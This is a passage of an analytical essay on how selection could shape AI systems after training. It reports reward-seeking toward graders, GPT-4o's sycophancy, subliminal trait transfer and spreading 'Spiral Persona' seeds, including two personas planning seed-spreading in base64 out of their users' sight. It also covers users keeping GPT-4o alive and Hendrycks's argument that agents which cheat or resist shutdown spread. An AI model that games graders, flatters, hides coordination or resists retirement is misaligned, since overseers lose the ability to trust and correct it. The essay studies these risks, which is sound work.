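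Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has internal representations related to its grader, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increases during training. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the grader representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This comes closer to supporting the strong reading of the selection argument than behavioural evidence alone can, because it links a representation of the grader to what the model does.

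Training models to exploit flaws in tests seems to strengthen their tendency to adopt the grader's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues also examined models that another group had trained this way. In gpt-oss-120b, the training raised the average shift towards that style from 33 percentage points to 86. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15, so the effect of such training can vary greatly between models.

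None of this shows a trait that acts to spread itself. Siding with the grader became more common in o3, but the experiments didn't test whether the model would do anything to preserve that tendency. The definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it to protect some other aim, so a schemer and a simple reward-seeker could get the same result.

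### An attempt to repeat the result

The o3 checkpoints aren't public, but the developers of the open model Olmo 3 have released versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported trying the same method on these versions during a course and not finding the effect.

This doesn't contradict the o3 measurements, but it counts against any claim that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning or too few kinds of task, or it may be less able to reason about graders. The invented documents may also have influenced it less, which was a problem in some of the o3 tests too. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need models that differ in only one of these respects.

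Reinforcement learning did affect how often models in the same family mention that they may be in a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes two versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and the outputs of the version with more training mention this about twice as often. Such mentions were very rare after the first stage of training on ordinary text. They became common when the model was trained on example answers, almost vanished when it was trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, and returned with reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that Olmo became a reward-seeker, because a model can recognise a test without prioritising the grader over its users.

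## Which deployment conditions supply variation, retention and selection

After a company releases a model, its weights normally stop changing, so every conversation starts from the same weights, and what the model wrote in the last one is lost unless it was saved. Variation is plentiful, since a model can answer the same question in thousands of ways, but without retention nothing can accumulate. *Darwin's LLMs* claims that natural selection is already shaping AI. For a released model, that depends on whether a pattern in one conversation can affect later ones. This can happen in at least four ways: companies retrain models on users' ratings, they reuse models' outputs as training data, agents read files that other agents wrote, and businesses competing for customers keep whichever model or prompt attracts the most.

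### Retraining on users' ratings

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This reward probably favoured flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together also weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, but it calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

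The variation came from the many answers the model sampled during training, and the weights retained the result. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the cycle from one release to the next averaged a little over two months.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares the results with those for the old one. The users liked the new version, and it did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it. OpenAI had therefore selected the model by users' approval twice, once in training and once before release, so the second round was unlikely to catch behaviour that the first had favoured.

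People could have stopped the update when they chose the rewards or decided to launch, but they stopped it only after release. OpenAI monitored use of the new version for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

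This was a single round of selection. Flattery could build up over several releases only if OpenAI used ratings of the flattering version to train the next one, but the company withdrew the update within days.

### A verbal habit in the training data

A more harmless habit lasted through several releases. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could choose. In 76 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

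The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread the habit further. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and the model learns the habit again. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit.

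Here the carrier was both the weights and a collection of example answers, and a cycle lasted about as long as the development of a new model. OpenAI could intervene by changing the reward or filtering the examples, and it did both after retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

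The habit outlasted the personality it came from. It is less clear how much of the habit was passed on through reused answers, because GPT-5.5's training may still have included the old reward. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, differing only in whether their training examples contained the creatures.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that never mentions it, so a word search can't find it as it can find goblins. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, train a "student" on the remaining lists, and ask the student its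 favourite animal. Students that start from the same original model as the teacher sometimes say cats. One hypothesis is that a network can't change the probabilities of some outputs without shifting unrelated ones, so learning the teacher's numbers also makes "cat" more likely.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was fragile in open models. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the originals unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. One student model, trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 per cent when it had none. The original model's rate was 9 per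 cent. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. The experiments on open models therefore can't establish how much subliminal learning matters in commercial training.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait could survive many such steps. They trained a model to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 continuations of number lists. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the continuations that contained only digits and punctuation, and repeated this process for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the model trained to prefer them always did. Across three such chains, the average rate of owl answers fell to 56 per cent in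 the next generation and 21 per cent in the tenth.

After the first step, about 90 per cent of the trait survived each generation. A rare pattern that copying errors erode at this rate needs an advantage of about 11 per cent per generation to hold its level. Nothing in the experiment favoured owls, so the experiment had retention but no selection for the trait. The trait may also fade faster in a typical chain, because the researchers chose two of their three starting models for producing an unusually large number of usable lists.

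The filter favoured some teachers over others. Eight teachers that differed only in their random starting conditions all mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. One chain failed at the first step because its teacher mostly wrote words. In two runs with a larger trainable addition, the teachers mentioned owls in 72 to 83 per cent of their number lists, the filter removed most of those lists, and the next generation hardly mentioned owls. A filter that removes explicit mentions of a trait can therefore retain the carriers that pass the trait on without showing it.

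Tests of behaviour can also miss the trait. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity had still shifted in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers'. When Vo and colleagues added the tenth generation's shift to the original model, that model mentioned owls in about 19 per cent of answers, even without the prompt.

Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that training a student model on paraphrases written by a model that preferred dolphins raised the student's own preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) finds that stricter filtering weakens this kind of transfer but does not eliminate it. Most of the evidence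 comes from teachers and students that share an original model, so recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for bad traits is more useful than inspecting the data alone.

### Copying along a chain

Agents can also pass patterns on as text, in memory files, shared prompts or libraries of saved instructions known as skills. New notes and edits supply the variation, and a cycle may be as short as one task. Whether anything accumulates depends partly on how well models preserve what they read.

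Researchers study this with transmission chains. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), each model receives only the previous model's output and a fixed instruction. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts a theorem by Griffiths and Kalish about chains in which each learner starts with certain expectations, updates them rationally on the previous learner's examples, and then produces examples for the next. Such a chain eventually reproduces the learners' starting expectations, whatever the first examples were. Similarly, human participants learning a relation between two quantities settled within four generations on a straight line that slopes upwards, even when the first examples followed a different rule. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes that, in practice, such chains therefore drift away from the evidence.

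A note may persist in agents' memory simply because any copy of the model would have written it. In Price's terms, this is change in transmission, which doesn't require selection. Selection can change the result, though. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes experiments by Kirby and colleagues in which people passed on invented languages. The languages degenerated unless people had to communicate with them, in which case they became easy to learn while staying expressive.

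### Forums and wikis written by agents

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote, so votes could act as a selection criterion. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether they did. For example, it took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the best three. On average they weren't, and shuffling the scores gave almost the same results. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make an agent's later posts more like that post either.

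Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, found that the software behind most of these agents runs each one every 30 minutes to 4 hours. The agent reads part of the forum and responds, but retains what it read only if it saves a note. A typical post makes up less than 1 per cent of the model's input, and most of the rest describes the agent's identity, tools and instructions. Agents fetch some of those instructions from a single central file each time they run, so whoever controls that file can change the behaviour of the whole forum within hours.

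Dube and colleagues add that the shared stream of posts can evolve even if no agent remembers it. Li and colleagues showed that agents don't learn from votes what to write, but a phrase could still spread because agents keep reading and reusing it.

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a few small public wikis without being asked. An agent typically lasted an hour or two and kept no memory, so information passed from one agent to the next only through the pages. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that new agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how common each was among those they could see. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten new agents put "Scout" in theirs.

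De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the names with a model that doesn't include quality. Each newcomer builds a name from three parts, copying each part at random from one of the last 30 names 93 per cent of the time and otherwise inventing a new one. The model produced 252 different parts, compared with the agents' 256. It has variation and retention, but drift instead of selection. A part evidently didn't need any advantage to become common, though the close fit doesn't rule out small advantages, which might hardly change the overall pattern.

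Copying was weaker where the agents already had habits. Suppose two forms compete, such as "confirmed" in capitals and in small letters. Let a be the chance that an agent writes the first form when it sees only the second, and b the chance of the reverse. If the first form has share p of what an agent can see, the agent writes it with probability

a + (1 − a − b)p

If each generation copies only the one before, the share moves towards a/(a + b) from any starting point, and the remaining distance shrinks by a fraction a + b each generation. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that a + b averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wikis and 0.28 for typographic habits. After ten generations, 39 per cent of the original distance would remain for a coined term but only 4 per cent for a typographic habit. As in the transmission chains, the models' own tendencies eventually determine the share, but a new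 term can last much longer because the models have no earlier habit to replace it.

### Misaligned values in shared memory

Random copying can spread any content, but Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) gives a reason to think that one kind would have an advantage. An AI that usually behaves well might occasionally come to care about its long-term influence, which would give it a reason to leave notes that make later copies care too. A value that was rare at release could then become common through the shared memory. Tests before release might miss it, and developers would struggle to simulate the process because the memory would build up over a long series of notes, each written in response to earlier ones.

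Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes reports of a later incident in which agents passed on information and goals through shared text, though they did not copy themselves in full. This is closer to the scenario, but adopting another agent's goal for a task is a smaller change than a lasting change in values.

The Alignment Forum's page for the post includes the counter-argument that selection among text memories should be less intense and more benign than reinforcement learning, so if training hasn't produced power-seeking values, deployment probably won't either. This comes with the caveat that the argument is weaker if developers work hard to prevent scheming in training and do nothing about it afterwards. The argument also assumes that the two processes favour similar things. But a note that persuades later copies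 of the model to preserve it has an advantage in a shared memory that it wouldn't have in training on separate tasks.

### Competition for audiences

In a market, the audience's preferences determine what is selected. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated one round of such competition with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about new items for false or harmful content.

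The table gives the results of the second method. Before training, a model would win 50 per cent of contests against itself. False content means misrepresentation of products in sales and disinformation in the other tasks.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
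| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 189 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The gains in popularity are modest too, but at least one appeared with real people as well as with the simulated audience. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent.

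It is harder to say whether the falsehoods helped. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. That claim could well attract buyers. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article said at least 78, which probably wouldn't attract more readers. Some errors may just have come with a more vivid and specific style. Finding out would require comparing true and false versions of the same message.

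In a real market, variation would come from different models, prompts and drafts, and businesses would retain the successful ones in weights or saved prompts. A cycle might last as long as an advertising campaign. A business can reject a winning pitch because it is false, but it may then lose customers to a rival that uses it. If all the rivals train their models equally well, each again wins half the contests, but the extra false claims remain, much as in the price-cutting game. Rules that bind every competitor are therefore more useful than restraint by one. El and Zou cite the American law against deceptive sales practices as an existing example.

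### Two deployments compared

A developer can often tell from a system's design whether selection is possible. The first deployment below is a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory. The second is a hypothetical fleet of agents that share a library of skills, which lists the most-used skills first.

| | Fixed model, no memory | Fleet with a library ranked by use |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Different answers to each prompt | New skills and edits to old ones |
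| Carrier | None after the conversation ends | The library |
| Criterion of selection | None | How often agents use a skill |
| Length of a cycle | No cycle | One task, perhaps minutes |
| New variants from successful ones | No | Yes, when agents edit skills they have used |
| Where people can intervene | Before release, or by withdrawing the model | Reviewing edits, changing the ranking, restoring an old library |

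Both deployments could use exactly the same model, so tests of the model alone wouldn't distinguish them.

Ranking skills by use creates a further problem, because how often agents use a skill depends partly on its rank. As with the restaurants in Jansson's simulation, an early lead can grow until a better skill that arrives later cannot catch up. A skill could also rise without helping anyone do a task, if its text advised agents to read it at the start of every job. Ranking skills by how often independent checks find the work correct would remove much of this advantage, although agents would still try the skills near the top more often.

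### What breaks the chain

Resets stop a trait from accumulating if they clear whatever carries it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. When the models learned to imitate those outputs, traits mostly faded or stayed the same, and in the rare cases where a trait grew stronger, the writing usually became less coherent. Traits could reliably grow when the researchers kept training a model to prefer its own outputs to others, but that growth disappeared when they started each cycle from the original model. In the owl experiment, every generation also started from the original model, but the preference still lasted for ten generations because the number lists carried it. A habit can therefore survive a reset of only the weights or only the data if the other still carries it.

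Separate memories limit how far a pattern can spread. Redwood Research suggests dividing a fleet's memory into several independent banks, deleting memories periodically and running some copies with no memory. This makes the fleet less useful, since agents can't learn from agents that use another bank. It also makes each population smaller, so a strange habit is more likely to take over one bank by chance, though less likely to take over all of them. Differences between banks may help people notice the habit.

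A second filter adds protection only if it catches bad patterns that the first one misses. Two filters that each miss a tenth of bad patterns will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but may still miss one in ten if they share a blind spot. OpenAI's A/B test shared a blind spot with the reward from users' ratings, whereas the expert testers noticed something was off. Redwood Research's version of an independent filter is a monitor that runs on the same model but can't read the shared memory, so a persuasive note there can't influence it. But without that memory, the monitor may also lack the context it needs to recognise a bad action.

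Low copying fidelity stops selection from building complex patterns, as Eigen's error threshold implies, but it gives little protection against patterns the model tends to produce anyway. If every copy of a model is slightly inclined to flatter, flattery will keep reappearing however badly the copies transmit it.

The number of cycles matters as much as the advantage in each. The headline with a 10 per cent advantage took about 48 rounds to spread from 1 per cent of a population to half. That many rounds would take between one and eight days among agents that wake as often as those on Moltbook, and about nine years at the rate of GPT-4o's major updates. Selection during retraining can be much faster than release dates suggest, because a single training run contains many rounds of sampling and reward. Even so, people may have little time to react to changes in a shared memory. OpenAI began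 withdrawing the flattering update four days after the rollout started. That was quick for a company, but too slow for the fastest of those agents, among which the headline would reach half the population in about a day.

A developer can reset weights, files and libraries, but not the text that users keep. One reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether people could serve as a memory bank between prompts. When someone saves part of a conversation and pastes it into a new one, they carry that text forward even if the model is fixed and has no memory. The chatbot characters known as spiral personas seem to have spread this way.

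## Chatbot personas that spread through their users

In the spring of 2025, people began announcing on Reddit that their chatbot had woken up. The chatbot had usually written most of the announcement, with many references to spirals, recursion and flames. Some posts included a short text that readers could paste into their own chatbots, meant to wake those too. In September, Adele Lopez described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A persona is the character that a language model plays in a conversation, and Lopez called these characters Spiral Personas. They are the best-documented candidate for selection among chatbots outside training.

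### From awakening to recruitment

Lopez read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. She did this by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, then a trickle of cases, then a sudden increase at the start of April. Nearly all the cases she could trace began with GPT-4o, which was almost a year old by then. She suspects that an update to the model on 27 March caused the increase, since the update that made it flatter users came too late, at the end of April. Users credited a change on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but the increase seems to have begun before that too.

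She tells the typical story month by month, though she warns that the timing varied a lot and that she partly chose the order for the sake of the narrative:

- **April:** A user who has been talking to ChatGPT a great deal reports that it has "awakened".
- **May:** The user introduces the persona on Reddit, with a long manifesto by the persona. The two call themselves a "dyad", and the user's earlier interests fade from the account.
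- **June:** The pair start a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a set of texts for recreating personas.
- **July:** The user pastes in the persona's words and adds little or nothing. Personas hold long conversations with each other through their users' accounts.
- **August:** Many users return to their old interests after OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o.

There are two kinds of text for recreating personas. A seed is a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two, meant to bring out a Spiral Persona in any chatbot that reads it. A spore is a longer record of one particular persona, meant to let that persona continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Users often share seeds but mostly keep spores for themselves.

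Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of this kind. In one transcript she found, a seed brought out a persona at once, and the user soon started a project apparently meant to spread seeds. One of her readers reported condensing a persona into a short text that restored it in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. So each step of a copying cycle has probably happened at least once. How often the steps follow one another is much less clear, because few users publish their full chats.

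### 115 recorded cases

When readers asked for numbers, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 in total. With about 800 million people using ChatGPT at the time, that would be between one user in 400,000 and one in 80,000. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026) adds that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project, and that about half the accounts under observation had stopped posting about spirals since August 2025. Lopez also wrote that article, so it is not an independent count.

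Lopez looked in places where people discuss AI sentience and recorded accounts that matched the pattern, so the cases are not a random sample. This is a reasonable way to find out what such cases look like, but it exaggerates the personas' tendency to spread. A persona that never asked its user to post anything would rarely appear in a search of Reddit posts, even if such personas were a hundred times more common than those that did ask.

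Her claims about the users have the same problem. She lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users. She thinks outcomes ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. She first wrote that most cases were clearly parasitic, but when a reader challenged this, she agreed that she might have overstated it and changed the wording. The later CivAI article still says that most cases seem harmful.

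### What parasites would predict

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) explores what would follow if the comparison with parasites were literally true. It first identifies the replicator as the pattern of information that passes between people and models, and treats the persona as a symptom of that pattern. A persona could then sincerely wish its user well even though the pattern it belongs to harms the user, so its friendliness would not guarantee safety.

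How much a biological parasite harms its host depends partly on how it spreads. A parasite that needs its host to stay active for a long time does badly if it makes the host too ill. The post applies this idea to four ways a persona can spread.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep coming back for months | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
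| Posts that recruit other users | To stay well enough to post persuasively | Higher |
| Texts that enter a later model's training data | To upload the text once | Potentially the highest |
| Messages directly between AIs | Nothing | Unclear, since nothing favours sparing people |

The comparison is weakest in the second row, as partly acknowledged in the post, because a user's dramatic breakdown may attract attention and so help the pattern spread.

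The post makes four predictions. Distinct strains should appear within a year or so, each suited to one way of spreading. Features that help transmission, such as a longing for continuity, should last longer than decorations such as spirals and alchemical symbols. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Very mild cases of harm should become more common and moderate ones less common, while severe cases continue.

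The first prediction can be checked in late 2026. If the personas still all look much alike then, that will be evidence against strong selection, according to the post. The published counts can't settle this, since the latest are from March and don't sort cases by route. But one reader of the post observed that new cases seem to have stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. A pattern that moved easily between models should have survived that loss better, although real parasites can also die out when they lose their main host.

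The closest thing to an experiment used AI agents instead of people. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred texts that persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. In one set-up, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an idea could survive only in the files they kept. Some texts spread through ten such meetings in a row. Several lost their original message but spread just as well. A text about AI welfare, for example, lost its claims about AI rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds, each recognising the next. This fits the second prediction quite well.

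Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones in these experiments, but that doesn't support the prediction about routes, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and no text could harm an agent enough to stop it passing the text on. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to such texts. The team also looked for them on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and found several attempts but no sign that any had been very successful.

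### Is anything inherited?

Spiral Personas meet some of the four conditions for selection to act on a loop. Seeds and spores vary, and posts, saved files and ChatGPT's memory can carry them forward. But it is doubtful whether the differences between versions survive copying.

One of Lopez's readers compared the personas to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other proteins were already capable of folding that way. Similarly, a seed might only trigger a persona that the model was ready to produce. If so, two quite different seeds would lead to much the same persona, and an improvement in one seed would not be passed on.

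There is good evidence that models do have this readiness:

- According to CivAI, the behaviour usually appeared without a seed, and GPT-4o would start talking about the Spiral with little encouragement.
- Anthropic found that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards spiritual themes, and one message consisted partly of rows of spiral symbols. Anthropic had probably collected that model's training text before the Reddit posts appeared.
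- Some users were upset to find their own chatbot's insights on other people's accounts and assumed that someone had stolen them. Lopez takes this as a sign that the ideas arose separately.

Papadopoulos and colleagues could test the same point directly, because the texts they bred also often mentioned consciousness, resonance and "nodes". They asked a model to write new texts of the same kind, without selection. Language about resonance appeared in 29 per cent of the new texts and 22 per cent of the bred ones, and science-fiction talk of nodes appeared in 86 and 79 per cent respectively. Selection therefore can't be the main source of these themes. The themes may still help a little, since texts generally spread less well once the team removed them.

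Lopez was unsure whether the personas were copying one another. She noticed that users seemed absorbed in their own AI and took little interest in anyone else's. Many of the forums they founded had about ten subscribers, hardly any votes, and no posts except the founder's, so a seed posted there would have had very few chances to reproduce.

Lopez gave more weight to the term "the Ache", which many personas use and by which they seem to mean the pain of losing continuity between chats. She knew of no human writer who had imagined this, so she saw its appearance in so many places as a possible sign of real experience. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) objects that these appearances count as separate evidence only if they are independent, whereas chatbots learn from largely the same text and their users read each other's posts. It suggests asking models from before the boom, in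 neutral terms, about the gap between chats. A more expensive test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without any Spiral texts. Nobody had run either test when the critique appeared in May 2026.

It's plausible that seeds containing a request to share them get shared more, but nobody has measured this or shown that the cycle repeats with improvement. Showing repeated improvement would take a dated collection of seeds in which later ones clearly descend from earlier ones and the changes that made people share them became more common. Lopez's readers couldn't agree on whether the pattern had been through even one full generation.

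A slower cycle could run through training data. Many of the manifestos are meant to influence future models, and a small amount of text may be enough. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and presented in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later described the condition to users as real. Researchers can also study an older persona, Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, whose instructions leaked onto the internet in early 2023. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) used those instructions to elicit the persona from 12 models, as part of a collection of 4,536 stories for studying how a persona passes between models. If later models produce Spiral Personas more readily, researchers will have to work out how much of this behaviour the models learned from the posts and how much would have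 appeared anyway.

### Users who wanted to help

Another of Lopez's readers thought the comparison with parasites left out the most important thing, the users' beliefs. If someone thinks their chatbot is conscious and afraid of being forgotten, posting on its behalf is an act of kindness. The reader compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that describes the churches and missionaries but never mentions what Christians believe.

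This is a fair objection to the word "parasite", but it doesn't replace selection as an explanation. Darwin's insects were only looking for food, but their choices still changed the flowers. If people repost texts that move them, texts that describe suffering have an advantage, whether or not anything is suffering. The reader argues that we can't predict which texts will spread without knowing what moves people.

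It also implies that users should stop once they no longer believe, and some did. One user believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned ChatGPT's claims and ChatGPT withdrew them. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity explained much of the behaviour. She thought many users also enjoyed a feeling of importance that the persona encouraged, though others suspected that these users already had the feeling.

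### Where the agency might lie

Lopez considered several explanations, which she didn't think were mutually exclusive. The personas might be friends asking for ordinary things such as company and rights. They might be parasites by accident, because a model happened to produce a set of ideas that causes its own repetition. Or they might be spreading themselves deliberately, perhaps even to take over. She thought it most likely that the parasitism was mostly accidental and that the personas were human-like and usually not malicious. She thought it debatable whether words like "trying" apply to them at all, though she was becoming more convinced that they do.

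The most striking evidence for a deliberate effort is a conversation between two personas in base64, a simple code that computers use to send data as text. Their users had presumably stopped following it, but Lopez decoded the messages and found a plan for spreading seeds, with a posting schedule for three websites and jobs for human recruits. However, language models are trained on a lot of fiction about secret societies and rogue machines, and they can write a plan like this without intending to carry it out. The evidence would be stronger if the personas had checked which seeds worked and changed their methods accordingly. Even then, it would be hard to rule out that the user was directing the effort, as Lopez acknowledges.

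She locates the agency, if there is any, in the persona and treats the model as the material it exists in. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* replies that the model can't be so passive, because GPT-4o started most of the cases while other models mainly continued them. The objection seems right, and it also weakens the case for selection among seeds, because the more the model contributes to the persona, the less a seed can pass on.

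### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users' attachment can also help keep a model available without any seeds. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent expressed dependence on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how committed protesters felt, not how most users felt. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, made up to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason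 for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent.

According to CivAI, an OpenAI employee said that many of the messages calling for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o". People who used the model for most of their writing would naturally use it for their complaints too, so this needn't mean that it was trying to preserve itself. But the messages could have the same effect as if it were. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

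After its return, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six months. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model, and did so on 13 February. Wu's collection contains more posts from around that date than from any other time, including the previous August, but this time OpenAI did not restore the model.

Users' attachment therefore helped GPT-4o to last, which is a small example of persistence selection, but it didn't pass the trait on to later models. For the trait to spread, OpenAI would have to build later models to inspire the same devotion, and it was aiming for the opposite. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. A less scrupulous company, or one that needed subscribers more, might have concluded from the protest that it should encourage attachment. Lopez worries that future models will read about the campaign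 and learn that it worked.

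## Bred by people or selected by circumstance

Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, but OpenAI decided when to retire it. If people decide which AI systems last, and can tell good ones from bad, selection should favour systems that are useful to people. If survival depends on something else, such as how hard a system is to delete, selection will favour that trait instead. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about which is more likely.

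### Competition between companies and armies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people could oversee the development of AI and still lose control of its evolution. He expects AI agents to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, imitate rivals and reuse training data that worked. Some designs will spread further than others because organisations adopt whatever helps them beat their competitors.

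Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. If one company forbids its agents to break the law and a rival only tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents have all the same legal options, plus illegal ones that are occasionally more profitable. Likewise, an owner who wants to save money will switch off an agent that is easy to remove before one that many employees depend on. Agents that cheat or are hard to switch off therefore become more common, even though no buyer asked for them. A careful developer can't stop this alone, because customers can go to a less careful one.

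His historical evidence is the move from programs with rules people could read, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that learn for themselves and are much harder to inspect. Competition probably drove that change, but developers gave up transparency because the new systems performed better. That doesn't show that customers prefer systems that resist control. Selfish traits will spread only if they still help an agent after its owners have had a chance to notice them and react.

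### Darwinian spaces

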